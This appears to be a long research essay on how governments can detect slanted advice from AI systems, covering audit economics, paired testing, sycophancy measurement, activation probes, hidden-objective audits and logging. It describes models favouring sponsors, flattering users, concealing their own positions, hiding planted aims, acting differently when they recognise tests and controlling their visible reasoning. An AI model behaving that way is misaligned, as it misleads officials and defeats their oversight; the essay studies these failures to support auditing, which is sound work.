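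An audit rate of exactly 20% leaves the advisor indifferent between honesty and slant. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) assumes that indifferent agents do whatever is worst for the auditor. Some auditing problems then have no exact optimum, because the auditor can always save a little by moving closer to the threshold but must not reach it. In practice, an office would audit at 21% or 22%.

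Das and colleagues also find that, under their assumptions, adjusting the audit rates after seeing all the reports doesn't help. One assumption is that no single person's report noticeably changes the overall pattern. That is reasonable for thousands of benefit claimants, but not for a ministry where one supplier's system writes most of the memos.

### An office that can change its mind

So far the office has fixed its audit rate in advance and stuck to it. Sticking to it is hard because, as Border and Sobel point out, an auditor who has induced honesty already knows what an audit will show and will owe the audited party a rebate for it.

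Suppose an audit costs the office 5 and catching a slanted memo saves it 100. If all the advice is honest, each audit wastes 5, so the office stops. The advisor then slants everything, and the office starts auditing again. The two sides settle where an audit just pays for itself. If a share s of memos is slanted and audits find half the slant, that happens when

s × 0.5 × 100 = 5

which gives s = 10%. In this equilibrium, the office audits 20% of memos, just enough to leave the advisor indifferent, and 10% of the advice stays slanted. The office's expected loss is 10 per memo. An office that could bind itself to the same 20% (or a shade more) would deter the slant and lose only the cost of its audits, about 1 per memo.

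Harsher penalties don't reduce the slant here. If the penalty rose from 9 to 99, the office would cut its audits to 2% of memos, which would be enough to keep the advisor indifferent between slanting and not slanting. The slanted share would still be 10%, because it depends on what an audit costs and saves the office. Cutting the cost of an audit from 5 to 1, however, would lower the share to 2%.

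A clean record makes it more tempting to cut back on audits. An office that audits 20 memos and finds nothing may decide that its supplier is honest. But if 10% of the memos are slanted and audits miss half of the slant, the office will still find nothing in 20 audits 36% of the time. Even if the supplier has been honest, it may have been so only because it expected to be audited.

Home Office experts checked 0.3% of the AI-generated asylum summaries mentioned earlier. At that rate, even if checkers caught every slanted summary they read, checking would deter slant only if the penalty were more than 330 times the gain from slanting.

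Border and Sobel suggest two ways for the brigands to make their promises credible. They could swear by a god everyone believes is vengeful, or they could set up a bureaucracy whose staff do better by following the schedule than by acting on the case in front of them. A ministry has only the second option, which raises the question of who should hold the power to audit.

### Who pays when the advisor is a model

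A language model has no money or career to lose. A penalty can deter slanted advice only if it falls on whoever could have chosen not to slant it.

The deployer is the easiest to hold accountable, because it wrote the system prompt and has a contract with the ministry. But it may earn less from the contract than from slanting its advice. Suppose the deployer makes €2 million from the contract and a battery company would pay it €5 million for favourable memos. If losing the contract is the only penalty, the ministry has to catch 71% of slanted memos to deter the deal. A fine could raise the penalty, though a small company can't pay more than it owns.

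A developer that sells to many governments has more to lose, since one proven case could drive away customers everywhere. It can also deny the charge more easily, because an audit of a memo might show that the model favours battery subsidies but not whether anyone trained it to. The slant could also come from an advertiser whose hidden text the model read while searching, and that advertiser has no contract with the ministry.

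A fine can't deter an unintended lean, because nobody chose it. It might still push developers to look for leans before selling a model, but it might also push them to overcorrect for fear of looking biased.

Without deterrence, auditing more memos doesn't reduce the share that are slanted, but audits can still correct individual memos and show when to replace the system. With the costs used above, an audit saves more than it costs if more than 10% of memos are slanted. If 30% are, each audit saves 15 on average and costs 5, so the office should audit every memo it has the staff for.

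Auditing below the 10% mark can still be worthwhile because an audit also provides information about other memos. If a model has the same lean on every battery question, and each audit has an independent 50% chance of finding it, five audits have a 97% chance of finding it at a total cost of 25. The office can then correct all its battery memos, including those it didn't audit, or buy another system that doesn't share the lean.

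### Detectors that catch some lies

An office may also have a tool that sometimes flags false statements, such as software that compares claims with a database. Three theoretical papers examine how such a tool affects advice when the only penalty is the reader's reaction.

Balbuzanov's *Lies and Consequences* (2019) shows that full honesty is possible even with a weak lie detector. In the budget example, where the advisor wants €4 million more than the right amount, any detection chance between 1% and 99% is enough. The official believes every figure unless the detector flags it. If a figure is flagged, the official spends the full €100 million when the figure is in the lower half of the range and nothing when it is in the upper half. Suppose the advisor sees that €40 million is right but says €44 million. Even at the lowest detection chance, it runs a 1% risk that the official will spend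 €56 million more than it wants. If the advisor's loss grows with the square of the gap between actual and desired spending, that risk is worse for it than telling the truth and getting €4 million less than it wants.

A perfect detector would undo this, because an advisor could use a false claim that is certain to be caught as a signal. For example, an advisor who sees €96 million wants exactly €100 million, and could get it by naming an absurdly low figure that the detector is sure to flag. The official could respond to flagged low figures differently, but any other response would suit some other advisor.

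No ministry should copy this scheme, because one false alarm could cost it €100 million. The official's extreme reaction is rational only because nobody lies in this equilibrium, so the official never sees evidence against their beliefs about liars.

Dziuda and Salas, in *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (2018), consider an advisor who always wants to make the best possible impression. Suppose every subsidy has a true score between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and the detector catches half of all lies. In one equilibrium, advisors whose subsidies score below 40 lie and claim more than 60, choosing higher claims more often. Claims between 40 and 60 are true, and the official believes them. The official values every subsidy with an unflagged claim above 60 at exactly 60, even when an advisor honestly reports a 90.

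The detector may also not help the official if the advisor can fix its reporting rule in advance, as in Ederer and Min's *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (2022). In the earlier example, the advisor praises every working subsidy and 3/7 of the failing ones, and the official extends 71% of subsidies. If a detector exposes half of the false praise, the advisor can praise 6/7 of the failing subsidies instead. Half of that false praise goes undetected, so the official still extends 71%. The official gains only if the detector catches more than 4/7 of the lies, because the advisor then can't make up for the caught lies even by praising every failing subsidy.

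The battery memo would pass all three detectors, since none of its statements is false.

### When looking makes advice worse

If an AI agent acts as well as advises, officials can also learn from its actions. *Auditing, Disclosure, and Verification in Decentralized Decision Problems* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2016) models a first decision maker who knows the state of the world, sets this year's policy and sends a message to a successor. The successor can either audit the first policy to infer the state or commit to relying on the message alone.

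Suppose an agent runs this year's battery scheme and an official sets next year's budget. The agent wants to spend €30 million more than the right amount in each year, and the official's own estimate of that amount is typically off by €20 million. If the official promises not to look at what the agent spent, the agent overspends by €30 million this year. Its advice may also be worthless, in which case next year's budget is typically off by €20 million. If the official will look, the agent has a further reason to overspend, because high spending now makes the right amount look higher. In the simplest equilibrium it overspends by €60 million. The official allows for this and sets next year's budget exactly right, but over the two years both sides are worse off than if the official had promised not to look.

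Auditing harms the successor when the first decision maker wants much more spending than the successor in both years, whoever decides. When each side just wants a higher budget while it is in charge, Anderlini and colleagues find that the successor is better off auditing. The harm also occurs only if the agent expects the audit and controls real money. A spending limit would prevent most of it.

### The price of attention

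AI has lowered the cost of producing advice but not the cost of hiring experts. Anthropic's study of its own workforce, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that in August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

The average hides large differences between departments. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the study's estimates, which assume a reading speed of 250 words a minute:

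| Department | Hours needed to read a week of agent output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours. Much of this output is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, and Anthropic uses AI far more heavily than a ministry does. But these hours are for reading alone, and checking takes longer.

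Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. The share of employees' sessions that went to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. One engineer whom Hochstein quotes compared the agents to children who ask for help as urgently with a juice box as with a bleeding finger. If an official lets the system decide what needs human attention, a slanted system could also direct that attention elsewhere.

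Deterrence depends on the share of memos that an office audits, so the work needed to maintain it grows with the number of memos. Suppose a team receives ten memos a week and audits two of them, spending a day on each. If AI raises the number to 60, auditing the same 20% takes 12 working days a week, more than two full-time experts can provide. If the team still audits only two, its audit rate falls to 3.3%. If an audit detects slant 50% of the time, the penalty must then be 59 times the gain to deter it.

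### Facts are cheap to check and judgments are not

Someone can recalculate a total or look up a citation in minutes, and software can do it faster, but redoing a judgment takes much longer. To check whether the battery memo gave the evaluations fair weight, the economist has to search for evaluations, read them and decide what weight they deserve, which is most of the work the memo was supposed to save.

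An office under pressure will tend to choose quick checks, and an advisor who expects this can slant whatever those checks don't cover. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti describe a loan applicant who can fake income, fake assets or earn a genuine credential. Faking costs 0.3 for income and 0.2 for assets, the credential costs 0.6, and an applicant caught faking loses 2. If the lender detects 5% of each kind of fake, the expected cost is 0.4 for faking income and 0.3 for faking assets, so the applicant fakes assets. If the lender detects 40% of both, those costs rise to 1.1 and 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. But if the lender detects 40% of fake assets and only 5% of fake incomes, the applicant fakes income, at an expected cost of 0.4. Likewise, an office that checked citations and arithmetic perfectly would still leave an advisor free to slant its judgments.

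Some judgments take less work to test than to settle. For example, the four two-way choices in Anthropic's slant experiment allow 16 versions of the analysis. Once the code exists, running all 16 should take little extra time. If the recommendation is the same in every version, the agent's influence on those choices did not affect it. If the recommendation changes, the expert can concentrate on the choice that changes it. Someone still has to notice that there were four choices, and running every version can't restore an evaluation that all of them left out.

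### Checking with another AI system

A second AI system can search for missing evaluations at little cost and pass suspicious memos to an expert. Suppose 10 memos in 100 are slanted, and the system flags six of those and nine of the 90 honest ones. An expert who audits the 15 flagged memos will see six slanted ones, compared with one or two in 15 memos picked at random.

But the expert would never see the other four. If the second system misses them for a systematic reason, such as a lean it shares with the first, audits will never catch or deter that kind of slant. An office that uses such a screen therefore still needs to audit some unflagged memos at random.

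The expert also has to be able to overrule both systems. When they disagree about whether an omission is serious, the expert has to know enough about battery subsidies to decide. That skill may fade with disuse. In an earlier Anthropic survey, some employees worried about losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code because producing output had become so easy.

Fewer people may be learning those skills. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that juniors' share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, while managers increasingly looked for judgment and autonomy. Hochstein objects that senior engineers have to start as junior ones. Economists who could redo the battery memo also have to start as juniors. If a ministry's reviewers used to find half the slant in the memos they audit but now found only a tenth, the ministry would have to audit every memo to get the deterrence it used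 to get from auditing one in five.

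## Testing the AI advisor directly

An auditor can ask an AI system the same question thousands of times, each time in a new conversation that carries nothing over from earlier ones. The auditor can therefore run paired tests, changing one detail at a time and comparing the advice, without waiting years to see how the advice turns out.

### Changing one detail

Economists have used the method on human advisors. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained people to pose as clients and sent them to financial advisors with different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a habit of chasing funds with high recent returns, a mistake that earns advisors money. Others, such as a low-fee, well-diversified set of index funds, went against the advisors' interests. The advisors encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with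 higher fees, even on clients who already held the low-fee portfolio. One meeting would have proved little, because an advisor can have good reasons to recommend an active fund, but the researchers could detect the slant because they controlled which portfolio each client brought.

A ministry could test its AI system on the battery subsidy in the same way. It could replace "battery" with "heat pump" throughout the file and keep every figure, or say that the request comes from the finance ministry. The auditor has to choose details that shouldn't matter, which takes some knowledge of the subject. If battery factories do more for other industries than heat pump factories do, for example, a difference in the advice may be justified.

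The auditor can also change the evidence the advisor sees. If the auditor writes 100 invented files in which the subsidy clearly works and 100 in which it clearly fails, the honest advisor described earlier would recommend extension 60 percentage points more often in the first set than in the second. The slanted advisor would do so only 35 points more often. Unlike judging the twenty memos, this test doesn't require agreement on how many real subsidies deserve to continue, because the auditor wrote the files.

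Auditors can question an AI advisor on a very large scale. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study of 16 million AI answers to election questions, and a ministry could generate several hundred pairs of answers in an afternoon. But asking one question 1,000 times measures the slant on that question only. To measure slant on subsidies in general, the auditor needs to ask about many different subsidies.

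For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models from three companies 36,300 invented profiles of Japanese voters, according to Stanford FSI, and asked which party each voter should support. Hall's essay *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* reports that changing one policy position moved the recommendations by 50 to 98 percentage points, while changing demographic details moved them by 0.5 to 7. All five models overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning positions. But when the profile contained no policy positions, three of the five recommended the governing Liberal Democrats, so a test that asked only for the models' favourite party would have missed the pattern.

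Miyazaki and Hall trace the result largely to the web sources the models could read. An auditor can check for this by running the same questions with web search on and off. The comparison would also help detect the effect of advertisements or hidden text written for AI agents, which a model encounters only when it searches.

A similar comparison can isolate what the deployer added. If the ministry's system recommends extending far more subsidies than the same model does without the deployer's system prompt, the likely cause is the prompt or the deployer's choice of sources. A lean that comes from the developer's training would appear in both, so this comparison would not reveal it.

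Auditors can also write the system prompt themselves, to test how a model behaves when its deployer has a stake in the advice. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) put models in situations where the company's income conflicted with the user's welfare. Most models favored the company in many of these situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The result suggests that a ministry shouldn't count on a model to refuse instructions to favor its deployer, though newer models may do better. It doesn't show that any particular deployer gives such instructions.

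### Testing the product that officials use

Many audits use software to send questions to a model through its API because that is fast. But the chatbot that officials use also has a system prompt, search tools and often a memory of earlier conversations. A ministry that tests only the model alone could miss slant introduced by any of these.

The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a team at Princeton, tested ChatGPT through the personal accounts of 160 people in five states. In the last days before the US midterm elections, these people asked ChatGPT questions about the election. They asked each question four times, twice with personalisation on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies, which were not given the personalisation setting, then rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans).

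The repeats matter because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so answers with different settings would differ somewhat even if memory had no effect. The team therefore measured the average gap between answers with different settings and subtracted the average gap between answers with the same setting. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers toward the user's party.

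The effect is small, and the analysis is preliminary. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to people who asked how to vote. The difference seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed. An official reading only one answer couldn't have noticed the difference.

Testing a chatbot with single questions may also understate how far it adapts. *AI Pandering* describes tests in which language models played users with different politics and held long conversations with ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users never stated their ideology, but the chatbots still moved toward the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. When a minister goes back and forth with a chatbot four or five times, as Wildberger describes doing, the exchange is closer to these tests than to a single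 question.

### Measuring flattery without knowing the right answer

An AI advisor that adapts to its user may still respond strongly to the evidence, or barely respond to it. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, propose a way to tell which. They model an AI whose objective combines accuracy and the user's satisfaction. The user has a prior belief about what is right and a preference about what they would like to be right. A sophisticated user knows that the AI's advice is tilted to please them and filters out the predictable part of the tilt, but still learns less than they would from an AI whose only objective was accuracy.

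A user's beliefs and preferences often agree, which gives the AI little reason to pander. In *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (2026), an article about the research from Northwestern University's Kellogg School, Egorov says the real problem is people torn between the two, especially if they are unsure of the truth. In the model, the AI panders to these users' preferences rather than their beliefs, and its messages can become extreme. One such user would be a minister who promised to save the battery industry but suspects the subsidy is a waste.

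A linear example, much simpler than their model, shows why filtering isn't enough. Suppose a system's recommended budget depends 70% on the evidence, 20% on what the user wants to spend and 10% on what the user believes is right. The evidence supports €40 million, but the user wants to spend €50 million and believes that amount is right. The system recommends 28 + 10 + 5 = €43 million. A user who knows these weights can subtract the €15 million that comes from their own wants and beliefs, then divide by 0.7 to recover the €40 million. But if the system's answers also vary at random by about €6 million, dividing by 0.7 increases that error to €8.6 million.

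An auditor doesn't know the weights, but can find them by changing the user's stated preference and stated belief separately:

| User wants | User believes is right | System recommends |
|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €50 million | €43 million |
| €70 million | €50 million | €47 million |
| €50 million | €70 million | €45 million |

Raising the preference by €20 million raises the recommendation by €4 million, so the preference has a weight of 20%. Raising the belief by the same amount adds €2 million, a weight of 10%. If the evidence, the preference and the belief all pointed to €10 million more, the recommendation should also rise by €10 million, so the three weights must add up to 100%, which leaves 70% for the evidence. This lets the auditor measure how much the advice responds to the facts without changing the facts or knowing the right budget.

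The two changes have to be separate because ordinary remarks mix them. Someone who writes "I support the subsidy" probably wants it and also believes that it works. If the advice changed after that remark, the auditor couldn't tell whether the preference or the belief had changed it, or how far the remark had shifted either one.

The last step assumes that nothing else influences the advice, which is a serious weakness when the concern is slant toward a third party. Suppose a battery company's wishes have a weight of 20% and the evidence only 50%. Every recommendation would be higher, but the differences between the rows would stay the same, so the auditor would again conclude that the evidence has a weight of 70%. The method measures flattery but misses a tilt that is the same for every user. To find that tilt, the auditor has to change the evidence as well. If the supported budget in an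 invented file rises by €20 million, this system's recommendation rises by €10 million, rather than the €14 million that a 70% weight would imply.

Measuring flattery is still useful, because users who underestimate it make worse use of the advice. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models two users with different priors who consult the same AI, which shifts its message toward each user's side. Suppose one minister expects the right budget to be €40 million and another €60 million, and each gives the AI's advice half the weight. If they allow correctly for the flattery, the advice narrows the gap between them from €20 million to €10 million. If the AI shifts its figure €6 million toward each minister's side and they allow for only €2 million, they end up €14 million apart. They are unlikely to be able to judge the amount of flattery by reading the advice, since participants in research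 described by Stanford University (2026) rated flattering and non-flattering AI as equally objective.

### The model's position and the user's

An auditor can look for a tilt that doesn't depend on the user by asking the model which side it takes and then checking whether its advice favors that side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, did this with six models and 220 contested questions about public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions, software engineering and trust in AI. The Amazon team made each model choose between two opposing answers six times per question and treated its usual choice as the model's position.

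The team then put the same questions in new conversations and in three other ways:

- **Advocacy.** The user asks for the best argument for one side.
- **Hypothetical.** The user has been asked the question, leans toward one side and wants help thinking it through.
- **Advice.** The user faces the decision personally, leans toward one side and wants the same help.

The model answered each question twice, with the user taking one side and then the other. Two AI judges scored every reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the model's own position. The average of the scores for the two versions measures the influence of the model's position, and half the difference between them measures the influence of the user's.

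Suppose a model, when made to choose, would end the battery subsidy. Its reply scores +3 when the user also wants to end the subsidy, and +1, still in favour of ending it, when the user wants to extend it. The model's position has an influence of 2 and the user's has an influence of 1. If the model argued fully for whatever each user wanted, its replies would score +4 and −4 respectively, so its own position would have an influence of 0 and the user's would have an influence of 4.

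In the advocacy version, all six models came close to that extreme. The user's influence averaged 3.87, and the models' own positions left almost no trace. When the user asked for help thinking, the models behaved very differently from one another. These are the results for the 50 policy questions in the hypothetical version:

| Model | Influence of model's position | Influence of user's position | Replies with no verdict |
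|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly agreed with the user. Grok argued for its own position, and all six of its replies about cancelling student debt began with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict, but for different reasons. When made to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4%.

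The hypothetical version may be the most relevant to a ministry, because an official who drafts a submission is helping with a minister's decision. The models pushed their positions least on policy questions, and more than four times as hard on moral ones.

The models seldom told users that they held a position of their own. In the hypothetical version, 31% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, with a rate of 46% when the user disagreed with the model's position and 16% when they agreed. Of these critical replies, 85% never mentioned that the model held a view. Sonnet disclosed a view in 42% of its critical replies and Muse in none. Disclosure was more common when the decision was the user's own, but still appeared in only 15% of all replies.

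Some developers publish results from the usual test of even-handedness, which resembles the advocacy version. Evaluators ask a model to argue for each side and compare the arguments. All six models would pass. The test shows that a model can argue for whichever side it is assigned, but an official who asks for advice leaves the choice of side to the model. A supplier could truthfully say that its system makes an equally good case for and against battery subsidies, even if the system always recommends extending them when asked what to do.

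Pradhan and colleagues measure the influence of a model's position, but a position isn't necessarily slant. A model that always advised against a wasteful subsidy and a model that favoured a client would both score highly. The study also used only one English wording for each version, and its users always stated a lean. AI judges did all the scoring, with no human ratings to check them against. A judge with a constant lean does little harm in a comparison such as the Princeton one, because the lean affects both sets of answers. It could do more harm here, because the measured influence of a model's position depends on where the judge sets zero on the scale.

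### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a fact or attitude from these activations. Pradhan and colleagues built probes for Ministral, Qwen and Muse, the three models whose weights are public. They labelled each request by whether the user's side matched the model's earlier choice, trained the probes to predict that label, and tested them on questions not used in training.

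On policy questions, Ministral followed the user almost perfectly, so its advice revealed little about the model's own position. The probe still identified that position with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53. A probe trained on four of the five subjects could also identify the model's position on the fifth.

A probe might pick up a signal that has no effect on the advice. To check, the team steered each model away from its own side by pushing its activations along the direction that separates disagreement from agreement. In the hypothetical version, this reversed the advice of Qwen and Ministral. Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. The probe read Muse's position least well, and Muse's advice on the moral questions barely changed when the team steered only the conversations where it disagreed with the user. A push of the same strength in a random direction did not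 reverse the advice. Steering away from the model's own side also did not change what the models wrote when asked to argue for a given side.

The strongest push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, and the team excluded the garbled ones. A push half as strong left 96% of replies readable and moved the advice in the same direction, so the garbling doesn't explain the result.

This is good evidence that a model can have a position that its advice doesn't show, but weaker evidence that auditors could find a position someone wanted to hide. The team needed to know each model's position to train the probe, and learned it by asking the model. A developer who slanted a model toward battery subsidies could also train it to choose neutrally when asked about them. The results across subjects suggest that an auditor might get around this by training the probe on subjects where the model answers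 frankly and then using it on batteries, but Pradhan and colleagues did not try this on a model trained to conceal its position.

### Searching for an aim that someone planted

Other researchers have built models with a hidden aim and asked auditors to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the automated graders that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned about the supposed flaws from documents the researchers had written. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model did not disclose its aim when asked.

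Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three with access to its weights and training data found the aim, using odd behaviour, internal features and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only question the model, and it failed. Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate. The three successful teams could also search documents that described the flaws, and a developer that slanted a model on purpose would be very unlikely to hand over such documents.

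Human audits are slow, so Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent. According to its *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), the agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. A single audit that finds no such aim is therefore weak evidence that the AI has none.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri et al., 2026) tests for behaviours closer to those that would worry a government. It includes 56 models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models did not disclose these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator did best with tools that needed only the models' answers, particularly tools that used other AI models to generate many different prompts. Tools that examined the models' internal workings sometimes helped, but less.

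This seems to contradict the earlier trial, in which only the team without internal access failed. That may be partly because the investigator used internal tools badly, since some tools that worked well on their own did not improve its results. The training method also mattered. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to catch than models that had learned it from examples, and further training against confessing made detection harder still. I conclude only that internal access is of little help to auditors who lack the skill to use it, not that a ministry can do without it.

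### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can show directly why their advice is tilted. If the reasoning behind the battery memo included a remark that the instructions favour extension, that remark would be more informative than several hundred paired tests, which can show that the advice is tilted but not why.

Reasoning that contains no such remark is much weaker evidence. Pradhan and colleagues switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum, so their study doesn't show whether the models' reasoning would have revealed their positions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully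 replace visible reasoning, so probes don't fully make up for the loss.

A ministry can also learn different things from each kind of access. With only a login, it can measure how its system's advice changes with the user, the evidence and the industry. The system prompt would show what the deployer asked for, and the training data might show how a slant arose. The model's activations can reveal a position that appears in neither the answer nor the reasoning, but they can't show whether that position is an honest judgment or serves a client.

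### Slant outside the tested range

A test covers only the requests the auditor thought of, and a conditional slant may appear only in response to others. Suppose a slant appears in one request in 1,000. An auditor who draws 3,000 requests at random has a 95% chance of including at least one that triggers it. But one slanted answer among 3,000 looks like ordinary variation, and the auditor would have to repeat and vary that particular request to notice the slant. If the slant appears in one request in 100,000, the auditor needs 300,000 requests for the same chance of triggering it at least once.

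Systematically trying combinations of listed features is more efficient if the list includes the ones that trigger the slant. With 50 industries, 20 departments and 10 budget sizes, there are 10,000 combinations, and asking about each one 20 times takes 200,000 requests, which is feasible for a machine. This method would still miss a slant that depended on something not on the list, such as the name of one company in an attached file or whether the conversation had reached its fifth round.

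Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so their behaviour in an audit may not carry over to real work. They can probably recognise a test more easily when it uses invented files. A ministry could reduce the risk by testing with real past cases and changing one detail in each.

Developers can run all these tests with full access to their own models, so a ministry might prefer to rely on their findings. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims of their own). METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident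 that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A developer could have good evidence about catastrophic harm and poor evidence about a tilted memo on batteries. But a slight tilt in a subsidy memo leaves less evidence than most of what such a report has to rule out. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, so a ministry that read only that version would have missed them. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

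## Institutional arrangements that keep detection possible

An auditor who wants to rerun last year's battery memo needs the model that wrote it, the system prompt, the official's file and the documents that the search returned. A ministry has to arrange to keep all of these before it suspects anything, because nobody can test a system prompt that the deployer has overwritten. It also needs people who can run the tests and who lose nothing by reporting what they find.

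### A view on record before the AI gives one

If officials write down a provisional view before opening the AI system, an auditor can see what the advice changed. Their later recollections are a poor substitute, since few of the analysts in Anthropic's slant experiment mentioned the agent when they justified their choices. An auditor can learn more from the direction of many changes than from any single one. Suppose 30 of 100 officials change their minds after reading the AI's advice, and 22 of the 30 move toward extending a subsidy. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The split would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove slant, because the officials might have started out too pessimistic about the subsidy.

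Recording a method in advance may help more than recording a conclusion. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large US trials on heart disease. From 2000, researchers had to register their main outcome before they began. Of the 30 earlier trials, 17 reported a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other things changed too, but registration stopped researchers from picking an outcome after seeing the data. Before anyone consults the AI, a ministry could likewise commit to counting only the jobs that would not exist without the subsidy.

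Experiments show that people follow AI advice less often when they commit to their own answer first, even when the advice is right. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that people followed wrong AI suggestions less often when the design forced them to think first, for example by giving their own answer. Participants liked these designs least. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded their own view before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong.

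The arrangement fails if officials fill in the form afterwards, or if the "first view" comes from an analyst who has already consulted the system.

### Logs and outcome records

A useful log records the prompt, the attached files, the documents retrieved, the model version and the answer. An auditor can combine these records with later notes of what happened to get the comparable cases that every statistical test of slant requires.

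In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) used such a record to score 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. They found the forecasts well calibrated and, if anything, too cautious. They could score them because the analysts had attached numerical probabilities, which a memo saying that a subsidy "may" protect jobs doesn't provide.

The main weakness is unrecorded AI use. Marsh cites research finding that undocumented use is already widespread in public administration, and asks whether documentation changes behaviour or only creates paperwork. A rule that exposes prompts to publication could also push officials back to using AI on their own phones. The ministry should hold the logs itself, because a supplier that can read them learns what the ministry is worried about and could tailor its slant to those concerns.

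### Which model answered, and on whose instructions

If the deployer changes a system in April, a test from March is weak evidence of how it will advise in June. Control over versions ensures that officials use the same system the auditor tests.

US defence agencies already have much of this control, which an ordinary chatbot subscription doesn't provide. They run a dedicated version of Claude, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic can't alter a model, shut it down or see the prompts after delivering it. Each update replaces the whole model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement without Anthropic's supervision.

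Freezing a model version also preserves any slant that training put there. The web pages that its search tool reads can still change, and a ministry with a two-year-old model will be under pressure to switch to a newer one. There is no evidence from human advisers on this practice, since no government has been able to keep a consultant unchanged between two rounds of questions.

A duty to disclose the system prompt covers the standing instructions that the deployer adds. The experiments with labels and warnings showed that readers make poor use of disclosures, but an auditor can use the system prompt to measure its effect on the advice.

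Grok's developer, xAI, began publishing the chatbot's system prompts after the tampering of May 2025. When Grok posted antisemitic messages that July, outsiders found a new instruction in the published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But xAI attributed the posts to a change in code upstream of the chatbot, which had added other instructions. Publishing the prompts gave outsiders a lead within days, but the published file did not include all the instructions Grok was following.

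Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, takes openness much further and imagines voters choosing parts of a government's system prompt. She warns that this could make decisions less diverse and produce a "monoculture" prone to catastrophic failure. She also notes that a developer can train the same preferences into a model, where they are much harder to see. A duty to disclose system prompts therefore gives anyone who wants to hide a slant a reason to train it into the model instead.

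### Auditors and the people who pay them

The US government has long relied on outside firms to check the security of its cloud software, and the company under assessment hires and pays the assessor. ProPublica investigated the review of one such product, Microsoft's GCC High. According to a former reviewer, two assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told the government's review office, FedRAMP, in 2020 that they couldn't get the information they needed from Microsoft. FedRAMP had encouraged such private warnings because it knew assessors might not criticise their clients openly.

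Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says it doesn't consider its discussions with FedRAMP back-channelling. The General Services Administration (GSA), the procurement agency that houses FedRAMP, denies that the system creates an inherent conflict of interest. But an audit loses much of its value when the auditor shares its real findings privately, because the agencies that buy the product see only the official report.

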